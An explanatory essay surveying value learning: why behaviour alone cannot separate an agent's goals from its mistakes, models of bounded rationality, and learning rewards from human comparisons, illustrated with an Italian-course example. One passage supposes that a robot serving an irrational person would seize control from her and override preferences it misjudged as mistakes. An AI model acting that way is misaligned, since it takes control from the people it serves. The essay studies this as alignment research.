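One commenter on the post suggested using evolutionary fitness to decide. If pressing X made the agent less fit, then X must have damaged it, and its goal was to press the left button. But this assumes that the agent's goals match what evolution favours. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar assumption about people, because human goals certainly differ from evolutionary fitness.

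People have their own versions of X, such as drugs, threats and sales techniques. Suppose the woman with the Italian course watches a second episode only when the streaming service starts it automatically. Automatic playback may override her wish to study, or it may just save her from having to find the remote control. Her policy already includes how she responds to automatic playback, so we can't tell from the policy which explanation is right.

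### Explanations that fit every agent

For any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate. They use a greedy planner, p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that they build from the agent's own behaviour:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a is what the agent does in state s, and 0 otherwise

A minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats every reward as its opposite, so −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Applied to the 250 evenings, the three pairs look like this:

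| Pair | How she chooses | Reward for each episode | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She follows her policy whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0, the same as any other year |
| (p_g, R_π) | She takes what is best at the moment | 1 | 250, the highest possible |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She takes what is worst at the moment | −1 | −250, the lowest possible |

So she may be indifferent to everything, or she may have had the best year possible, or the worst. Under all three accounts, she would also do the same thing if the television broke.

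The greedy pair is a formal version of the chaining inference. It counts every step as wanted just because she took it, then adds up the steps. If she had done the exercises on ten of the evenings, her total would have dropped to 240, so her actual year comes out as ideal.

A far-sighted planner with the reward function R_π would make the same choices as the greedy one. Each step already brings the largest reward available anywhere, so she could never gain by giving something up now. Her local preferences therefore always agree with her overall preference, which makes inferring one from the other look valid. This agreement doesn't show the observer that she wanted the year, because the definition of R_π guarantees that conclusion for any agent, including the self-torturer and the people who kept pressing the wrong key.

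None of the degenerate pairs can describe someone who does some things well and others badly. The agent always gets the best possible result under the first two pairs and falls short of it by 1 at every step under the third. Most people would say the woman is good at finding the remote control and bad at planning her year, which only a less uniform pair could express.

### What a wrong explanation could cost

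Suppose an assistant has to act for someone without knowing her reward function. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best total she could have had and the total that the policy brings her:

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

Here V*_R is the value of the best policy for R, and V^π_R is the value of π under R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

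We can see why by comparing a reward function R with its opposite, −R. A policy's total under −R is its total under R with the sign changed, so the best policy for −R is the worst one for R. When we add the two regrets, the assistant's own totals cancel out:

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = best total for R − worst total for R

At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half of this gap. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the theorem.

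In the earlier example with ten evenings, the student's best possible total was 27, and her worst was 0, from staying with the verb tables. An assistant that keeps her watching the series gets her 10. If her tastes are as we described, the regret is 17. If they are exactly the opposite, the series gets her −10 when she could have had 0, so the regret is 10. The two regrets add up to 27, and no policy could keep both below 13.5.

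This is a worst case. An assistant that considers the opposite tastes very unlikely will expect to do much better. But it can't have learned from her behaviour that they are unlikely, since her behaviour fits both sets of tastes.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists always have more than one theory that fits their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This rule is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

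1. Take the shortest program that produces a compatible pair. With a brief addition, which applies the planner to the reward function, it produces the policy.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, they give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and then pick the action with the highest reward.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

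If the simplest pair took a million bits and the additions took 300, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,300.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If (p, R) is compatible with an agent, so is (−p, −R), and the two programs differ by little more than two minus signs. The woman may be a bad planner who wants to learn Italian, or she may want to avoid learning it but have a planner that reverses every reward and then plans in the same way.

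In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation only ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Another language may express the reversed pair more briefly, and then the same rule favours the opposite goal. When the difference is only a few bits, the observer's choice of language may decide the answer.

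Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Such an account would have to describe people's biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

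People also disagree about what is rational. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a problem about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whether an account of an agent is sensible therefore depends partly on who is judging, which a record of the agent's behaviour doesn't show. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive goals from behaviour, and none has found one.

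These arguments show that a sensible account is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy. If a brain works by planning towards goals, the shortest description of its behaviour may contain those goals and that planner, in which case a search for the simplest pair would find them. Similarly, one could "explain" everything that happens by a single law that lists all events, yet few physicists conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding laws.

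Armstrong answers that physicists are trying to predict events, and an observer who has the complete policy can already do that. Dividing the policy into a goal and a planner adds a judgment about which acts are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple way to infer these judgments from the acts. The conjecture seems to remain open, but even if it is false, an observer who relies on simplicity still has to explain why the agent has one goal rather than the opposite one.

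Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. An observer could require an explanation to run quickly as well as be short, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. A rule that favours simple goals would select the goal that gives everything a reward of zero, and a rule that favours simple planners would select the greedy planner. An observer could require the goal and the planner to be about equally complex. That excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that treats the agent as indifferent in half its situations and greedy in the rest.

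### Utility functions over whole histories

Decision theorists have long known that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can rank complete histories. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Apples may have a higher utility for her than oranges, but a function that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other explains her behaviour just as well.

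This older result assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, so the agent must rank the history it brings about at least as high as any other it could have had. The woman with the Italian course would therefore have to like her year of television. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of rationality, so she may like the year, hate it or not care.

One reply to the older result is to coarse-grain outcomes, treating two histories as the same outcome unless someone might plausibly care about the difference. If a robot twitches in a random pattern, a utility function could rank that exact pattern above all others, but nobody cares which pattern it is. If all such patterns count as one outcome, no utility function over outcomes can favour the one that occurred. The trader who pays to trade in a circle also stops looking rational if the only outcomes are what people own at the end.

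Coarse-graining makes the claim that someone maximises utility less empty. But the observer has to know which differences the agent might care about, which is part of what they were trying to find out. If the outcomes leave out too much, they also leave out real goals. For example, a snapshot of the world at a single moment may not show whether someone kept a promise or broke it, and it can't show whether an author achieved her goal of having at least one person read her book in every year of the next thousand.

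Whether the woman with the Italian course made a mistake depends almost entirely on what we count as an outcome. If we count only what she can do at the end of December, her year looks like a failure, but if we also count how pleasant each evening was, the year may have been just what she wanted.

### Whether modest assumptions would be enough

The theorem applies to people as much as to computers, yet people often judge each other's goals correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, which include beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The disagreement is over how much an observer has to assume.

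Some commenters on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* thought that little was needed to separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. One described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this was enough to reject any account on which he wanted the opposite of what he did. Another suggested requiring that the agent be much better than chance at achieving its goal and that its planner be quick to compute.

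Armstrong agreed that such assumptions rule out the examples in his post. He said that any particular goal is easy to reject, but a huge number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. An observer who adds enough examples to exclude them all has in effect written out the right goal by hand. The first commenter objected that each test removes a large class of goals at once. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the remaining goals are close to the right one.

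The assumptions may also be false. Another participant asked what would follow if human actions, through effects we don't yet understand, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An observer who assumed that people are better than chance at getting what they want might then conclude that they want the terrible future. The commenter who had proposed the requirement also noticed that it tends to pick out things that are useful for many purposes, so an observer might decide that someone who works hard for a salary wants money above all.

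Armstrong asked for the assumptions to be stated explicitly, and the first commenter sketched a scoring rule. A pair (p, R) would gain points if it predicted what people do. It would gain more if R was high for what they did and low for what they did not do, and lose points for complexity, especially in R. Under the second criterion, goals score higher for resembling R_π. For the woman with the Italian course, a simple goal such as "watch television in the evening" would score very well. The rule therefore contains the chaining inference as an assumption, although its author meant only to rule out absurd goals.

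An observer might learn more by looking at how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table include another king and two tens. This gives her a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can match his bet (call) or give up the hand (fold), and she calls.

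She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. She may instead be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, and both explain the call:

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| What her procedure examines | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
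| When she calls | Her estimated chance of winning is above one half | Her estimated chance of winning is below one half |

If we could read Alice's procedure, we could tell whether her behaviour reflected a goal or a mistake, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really stood for her chance of winning. In a computer program, a helpful label might indicate what a quantity stands for, but a brain has no labels, so we would need to know what its states represent. Even then, we would be assuming that a procedure of a certain kind shows what a person wants.

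### The model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what engineers would use inferred goals for. He describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks even this problem is wide open.

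A system can match an expert by copying her, but to do better it has to know which parts of her behaviour to leave out. More accurate predictions don't help with this, because a perfect model of a person produces a perfect imitation of her, mistakes included. A program that perfectly imitated the woman with the Italian course would spend its evenings watching television, as she does. To avoid this, the program needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. The program will treat any behaviour that this model doesn't cover as an expression of her goals.

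An observer's conclusion about her goal depends mainly on what the observer assumes about her mistakes. An observer who thinks they are random slips will conclude that she wants the television, because random slips would not favour it on 250 evenings. One who thinks she doesn't look beyond bedtime can't rule out that she would rather learn Italian. One who thinks she wrongly believes the exercises are useless will expect her to start studying as soon as someone corrects that belief.

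Engineers mostly treat mistakes as random noise around the best action. Christiano thinks this is good enough in simple tasks, but he points out that human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not the kind of goal people want to infer. He also doubts that describing how people depart from rationally pursuing fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely.

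The choice of error model matters most when a system can overrule the person it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. If it had wrongly classified one of her real preferences as a mistake, it would override that preference too.

### Building a goal from partial preferences

Armstrong responds by openly choosing some normative assumptions and constructing a goal from the partial preferences mentioned earlier, such as a wish to be rich rather than poor. His main assumption is that these preferences exist in people's mental models, the ways they picture situations to themselves.

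Armstrong would use short hypothetical questions to collect partial preferences that a person is not currently thinking about. The questions have to be short because a long description might create the preference it was supposed to reveal. He would then weight each preference by its strength, extend it to situations the person has not considered, and add all the preferences together. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others.

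Suppose the woman with the Italian course gives each evening of television a weight of 1 and being able to speak Italian a weight of 200. The 250 evenings of television then outweigh the Italian. If she also wishes she cared less about television, and this wish halves the weight of each evening, the evenings total 125 and the Italian outweighs them.

The best argument for this approach is that it uses information that behaviour lacks and has some protection against disaster. For example, nearly everyone has strong partial preferences against complete loneliness, so even a rough version of the method should give a very low rank to preventing all human contact, although contact sometimes hurts. The method also allows for conflicting preferences, since it can find a compromise in most cases.

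The main difficulty with Armstrong's method is that its result depends on many choices that no observation can settle. In the example, the answer changes if the woman's wish to care less about television reduces the weights by a tenth instead of a half. Armstrong accepts that he is constructing a goal rather than discovering one, and hopes that any reasonable set of choices would avoid terrible outcomes.

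*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through the example suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine these preferences. Applying the procedure to real people would also require working out which brain states stand for "I" or "rich", and how to extend preferences, such as wanting happy experiences, to beings very unlike us. A person who is told what her true preferences are may also deny that she has them.

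### Learning only narrow goals

Ambitious value learning is the attempt to work out what a person wants overall, well enough to act on it better than she could. Narrow value learning is limited to what she wants in a particular task, such as getting to the station or tidying a room.

Christiano argues that observers can already infer goals in domains that are narrow enough, because people behave almost rationally there and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. If a driver brakes late at one junction, an observer who can compare it with a hundred other journeys can safely call it a slip. A person can also see the result of a short task and object to it, so errors can be caught before they accumulate. This may be all that a useful assistant needs for many purposes.

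Narrow value learning is difficult to rely on for many important decisions, such as Christiano's examples of designing a city, running a company and setting good policies, because their consequences extend beyond any narrow domain. A correct narrow goal may also contribute to a chain that the person would reject. An assistant that learned only what the woman wants between dinner and bedtime would be right to put on the next episode each of the 250 times. Narrow value learning avoids the chaining inference, but an assistant can still help bring about the chain.

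It may also be hard to learn narrow goals without knowing something about larger ones. If a stranger asks late at night where the pharmacy is, most people will direct him to one that is still open, because they assume he wants medicine. Christiano allows that engineers might build a solution to the whole problem out of narrow ones, but he thinks it would take new ideas.

### Whether there is a consistent goal to find

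All the approaches so far treat a person as someone with goals who sometimes makes mistakes. Economists who study irrational behaviour often do the same when they ask what would be good for people. They try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification (*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, 2016). They argue that it implicitly assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its actions.

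Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. She may really prefer one of them and be misled by the arrangement, or she may simply want whichever she sees first, even with complete information, perfect attention and unlimited willpower. No rule of good reasoning requires her to want the same dessert in both cases, so removing her errors would not necessarily reveal a single preference.

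Thoma (2020), who calls the critique powerful, notes that people often choose differently in different contexts, even when the difference in context doesn't seem relevant. When they do, economists can't represent their behaviour with one integrated set of preferences. The argument suggests that the woman with the Italian course may want to learn the language when she is looking at the brochure and want to watch the episode when she is on the sofa, with no deeper preference to decide between them.

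Some economists and philosophers deny that purification needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences are those that meet a standard of consistency, whether or not anything in her head produced them. This answers the psychological objection but may leave the observer with too many candidate preferences. A consistent version of the cafeteria customer could always take cake or always take fruit, and the observer can't choose between these on consistency alone.

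Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they have to choose. They propose that a person evaluates her options by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then acts. The weighing may fail. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom may judge neither option better, but not judge them equally good either. No single utility function can represent this, because it must rank one of any two options higher or rank them equally.

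Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful about identifying mistakes. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, which they think might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result even though a preference for simple explanations does not. This is consistent with the theorem because it is still an assumption about the planner. If people construct their preferences in three stages, the observer must infer more than a reward function and a planner from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values, and suggest also using what language models have learned about the meaning of words such as "helpful".

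The best argument for these views is that they explain why careful observers keep finding inconsistent preferences, without treating each inconsistency as a failure to follow a hidden plan. Their main difficulty is that people do sometimes make plain mistakes about their own goals. Hardly anyone who saw the combined results of the two bets chose the worse total, and some people in the two-key experiments chose better after a hint. They seem to have wanted more money all along. This would be hard to explain with a theory that gave up consistent goals altogether, so the critique is more convincing for desserts and careers than for sums of money.

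If the woman with the Italian course has never compared whole years, she may have no preference between them for an observer to get right or wrong. Asking her to compare two years might then lead her to form a preference for the first time, and which year she prefers might depend on how the two are described.

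## Inferring goals with a model of the agent's limits

An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent intended an outcome or reached it by mistake, so inferring the agent's goal requires an assumption about how it plans. Computer scientists write this assumption as a formula that gives the probability of each action for each possible goal. A program can then find the goals that make the observed actions likely. The result depends on how well the formula matches the agent's real limits.

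### Mistakes as random noise

The most common formula is called Boltzmann rationality. It says that an agent in state s takes action a with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a))

The number α describes how reliable the agent is. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action. When α is above 0, the agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. For example, if α is 1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time when it is better by 1, and 95% of the time when it is better by 3.

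Suppose that an evening of Italian exercises, counting everything that follows from it, is worth 1 more to the woman with the course than an episode is. With α at 1, the formula gives her a 27% chance of watching television on any one evening, and about a 2 in a million chance of watching on ten evenings in a row. If the episode is instead worth 1 more, the chance that she watches on all ten evenings is about 4%. An observer who uses the formula should therefore treat the ten evenings as evidence favouring a taste for television by 22,000 to 1.

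The formula leads to this conclusion because it treats each mistake as independent of the others. But if she never thinks past bedtime, she makes the same mistake for the same reason every evening, and the observer learns little more from ten evenings than from one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as noise may predict very well when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

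The formula also leaves out how hard it is to find the best action. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to find but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann formula cannot explain this change, because neither route's value has changed.

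### The same three evenings under two planners

All of the alternatives use Bayes's rule, which says how to revise the probability of a goal after seeing some choices:

P(goal | choices) ∝ P(goal) × P(choices | goal, planner)

Suppose an observer sees the woman choose an episode on three evenings. The observer considers two goals, which seem equally likely beforehand:

| | She longs to speak Italian but hates exercises | She doesn't care about Italian and finds exercises tolerable |
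|---|---|---|
| Reward tonight from an episode | 1 | 1 |
| Reward tonight from exercises | −1 | 0.5 |
| Later benefit of one evening's exercises | 4 | 0 |

If she longs to speak Italian and plans far ahead, she compares 1 for the episode with −1 + 4 = 3 for the exercises. If she considers only tonight, she compares 1 with −1. With α at 1, the update comes out as follows:

| | Long-sighted planner | Short-sighted planner |
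|---|---|---|
| Chance of an episode on one evening, if she longs to speak Italian | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of an episode on one evening, if she doesn't care | 62% | 62% |
| Chance of three episodes, if she longs to speak Italian | 0.2% | 68% |
| Chance of three episodes, if she doesn't care | 24% | 24% |
| Probability that she longs to speak Italian, after three episodes | 0.7% | 74% |

More evenings of the same kind would only make the two conclusions more extreme. After ten episodes, an observer who assumes she is short-sighted would be 97% sure that she longs to speak Italian, while one who assumes she is far-sighted would put the probability below one in ten million. An observer who starts out undecided about which kind of planner she is can infer that along with her goal. After three episodes, this observer would be 79% sure that she is short-sighted and 59% sure that she longs to speak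 Italian.

The 74% should be treated with some caution. A short-sighted woman's choices depend only on how she feels about tonight, so they can show only that she dislikes the exercises. They count in favour of Italian only because the observer paired a dislike of exercises with a love of Italian and left out the other combinations. A woman who hates exercises and doesn't care about Italian would have made the same three choices with the same probability. With the right planner, the observer avoids a wrong conclusion, but the choices still contain no information about a benefit that she ignored when she made them.

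In other situations, an agent's limits can make its behaviour more informative about its goals. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver in traffic. A far-sighted driver may take the same route whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver pulls out to pass at once if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so an observer can tell whether she likes speed. Chan and colleagues simulated agents with eight kinds of bias in small random environments.

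For seven of the eight biases, an observer with enough data and a correct model of the bias could learn more about the reward function from an agent with some degree of that bias than from a perfectly rational one. An observer who treated a biased agent as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored its behaviour. An observer who modelled the right kind of bias, with only a rough idea of its strength, still did better than one who assumed noise. In these simulations Chan and colleagues knew the true bias and the true rewards, which nobody knows for a real person.

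### Tastes, beliefs and temptation together

Evans and colleagues built a program that infers a person's limits and tastes at the same time. Its input is a record of someone's moves on a small map with several restaurants. Its list of unknowns is long:

- how much the person likes each restaurant, both on arrival and afterwards
- which restaurants the person believes are open
- whether the person discounts hyperbolically, how steeply, and whether naively or with foresight
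- how noisy the person's choices are

The program goes through combinations of goals and limits and simulates how a person with each combination would plan. It then applies Bayes's rule to the observed moves to calculate the probability of each combination.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Another branch was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she wanted a doughnut all along. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passes the shop. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

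In another example, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program inferred a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who judged the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

Both figures are close to an even split, and the margin of error on the 54% is 7 points. They support the modest conclusion that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one. They don't show that the program was right, because it was compared only with other people's judgments. When people didn't know what Alice believed, they more often suggested that she hadn't known about the closer branch, or liked the second one better, than that she had given in to temptation.

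### Agents that plan a little way at a time

A person may have steady tastes and correct beliefs and still fail because planning takes effort. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a limit, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. The limit varies at random, and medium-length searches are the most common.

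The program receives the agent's moves one at a time. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predicted the latest move. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, which saves much computation. After every move, it outputs a probability for each goal.

In one test, an agent had to collect single-use keys to reach a gem behind locked doors. It used its first key on a door near the blue gem, without noticing that it needed two more keys, and got stuck. The chaining inference would lead to the conclusion that the agent wanted to be stuck, but the program concluded that it wanted the blue gem.

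Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's judgments with those of eight people on ten such records. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for a program based on Boltzmann rationality. The Boltzmann program did badly when an agent turned back, because random noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps. The researchers also measured how often each program's top guess was right three quarters of the way through a record:

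| Task | Possible goals | Replanning model | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model shown the records in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The scores of 33% and 5% are no better than guessing, mainly because the Boltzmann program could not finish calculating the values in tasks this large. When it was given the records in advance and could focus its computation on the relevant states, it overtook the replanning model by this late stage. The table is therefore better evidence that the replanning model needs little computation than that it describes people's mistakes correctly. On records from five real people, the replanning model identified the goal 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks.

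All these tests gave the program a short list of possible goals that did not include getting stuck. The program therefore never had to distinguish an agent that wanted the blue gem but got stuck from one that wanted to get stuck.

### Inferring how far an agent thinks ahead

Jacob and colleagues infer the amount of computation an agent does, which they call its inference budget. If b is the budget and R the reward function, the probability of an action is an average over possible budgets:

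P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

Given records from several people or groups, the program looks for the single reward function, and the distribution of planning budgets in each group, that together make the recorded actions most likely. This is practical for planning methods that can stop at any time with a usable answer, because a 20-step search also produces the answers for every smaller budget.

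| Task | Rival model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move in a maze | 20% | 44% |
| Identifying the colour a speaker means, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Identifying the colour a speaker means, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Predicting the next move in human chess, players grouped by strength | 43.77% | 44.17% |

The large advantage in the maze is unsurprising because the budget model generated the data. The program recovered the budgets there almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the rewards, so even under ideal conditions it inferred the agents' limits better than their goals.

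In chess, the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for stronger opponents and for games with more time, as expected. But the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, and they estimated the value of positions before they estimated the budgets. The experiment therefore supports their account of the players' limits, but it did not test whether the method can discover an unknown goal.

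### Three ways to read a comparison of clips

An observer can also ask people to compare behaviour instead of watching them act. Researchers show someone two short clips of a robot or a game character, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to many such answers. To do this they have to assume what the person was judging. There are three common readings:

- **Partial return** is the reward inside the clip, Σ r(s_t, a_t).
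- **Regret** is how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones, −Σ A*(s_t, a_t), where A* is the advantage measured against the best policy.
- **Bootstrapped return** is the reward inside the clip plus the value that the person believes the final state has, Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. In clip A it earns 1 and reaches a dead end. In clip B it earns 0 and ends beside an uncollected prize of 10.

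| Reading | Clip A | Clip B | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 | 0 | A |
| Regret (lower is better) | 9 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, if the person thinks the robot can take the prize | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, if the person thinks the prize is locked away | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | A |

The regret of clip A is 9 because the robot could have got 10 from the fork but got 1. Regret and bootstrapped return can rank clips differently when the clips start in different places. A robot that starts in the dead end and stays there makes no bad decision, so its regret is 0, the same as in clip B, but its bootstrapped return is 10 lower.

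Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested partial return against regret in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They taught people a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays a little for most moves. Fifty people then made 1,812 comparisons between clips of the game. Because the researchers had set the payoffs, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip.

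Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return (lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69). These losses mean that people's actual answers typically received a probability of about 57% and 54%, so neither reading predicts single answers well. People favoured clips that improved the van's position, even when the researchers held the difference in reward inside the clips constant. Both readings produced reward functions that led to near-perfect driving when there were plenty of comparisons, but regret succeeded more often when there were few.

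The participants had learned the rules, and the researchers excluded those who scored poorly on a rules test. This suits the regret reading, which assumes that people can recognise a good decision.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover the best policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not be enough, even when the observer reads them correctly. Suppose a robot can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth taking, and if it is 9, it isn't, but someone who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases.

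### How a wrong reading changes the goal

To see the effects of misinterpreting people's judgments, suppose people judge the robot's single steps by bootstrapped return, but an engineer treats their answers as judgments of partial return. The robot can also step back from the prize to the fork, for a reward of −1. The task ends when the robot enters the dead end or takes the prize.

| | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward minus 10 | Learned reward minus 25 |
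|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the fork to the dead end | 1 | 1 | −9 | −24 |
| From the fork to beside the prize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −15 |
| From beside the prize back to the fork | −1 | 9 | −1 | −16 |
| Taking the prize | 10 | 10 | 0 | −15 |
| What the robot does | Takes the prize | Walks back and forth for ever | Takes the prize | Enters the dead end |

The engineer has counted the value of being near the prize as a reward for going there. A round trip between the fork and the prize has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of 19, so the robot never finishes. The last two columns fit people's answers equally well, because comparing two single steps reveals only the difference between their scores. In the final column every step has a negative reward, and the robot prefers ending quickly at −24 to reaching the prize at −30.

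The "minus 10" column gives the true advantage of each step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that an engineer who assumes people choose by partial return, when they actually choose by regret, learns an approximation of these advantages. The mistake is harmless if the best action in every state scores exactly 0, because the robot still follows the best policy. This may explain why the partial return reading has worked well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

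Small errors in learning can break that condition. In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared robots that acted directly on the learned advantages with robots that treated them as rewards. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the researchers had correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them, based on whether the robot could collect a positive total reward by going around in a loop.

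A partial remedy is to include clips in which nothing happens after the task ends, with their reward fixed at 0. When people judge by regret, this brings the best scores closer to 0. It would not help the engineer in the table, because people who judge by bootstrapped return would score a finished task at 0 and a step towards the prize at 10, which favors the version in which the robot never takes the prize.

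### Separating goals from beliefs

The bootstrapped reading allows for people who are wrong about the world. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove what they call an alignment theorem for it, from two axioms:

1. Some reward function represents the person's preferences between whole, endless courses of events, including uncertain ones.
2. The person imagines some way in which events continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole course that begins with it. In the imagined future, the starting point makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run.

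The theorem then guarantees that some reward function r and value function V together explain all her comparisons as comparisons of bootstrapped return, and that in any such pair, r correctly represents her preferences between whole courses of events.

The first part holds because what she imagines after a clip depends only on where the clip ends, so a single number V for each final state can represent it. False beliefs change V but not r, apart from adding the same constant to every reward. If she wrongly thinks the prize is locked away, a program can attribute her choice of clip A to a low V for the place beside the prize, without concluding that she doesn't want the prize. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the comparison depends only on reward.

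Marklund and Van Roy tried this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two gave different answers, but the program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards.

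The theorem assumes that the program uses the right reading. With unlimited data, these combinations recover the person's goal:

| What the person judges by | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
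| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

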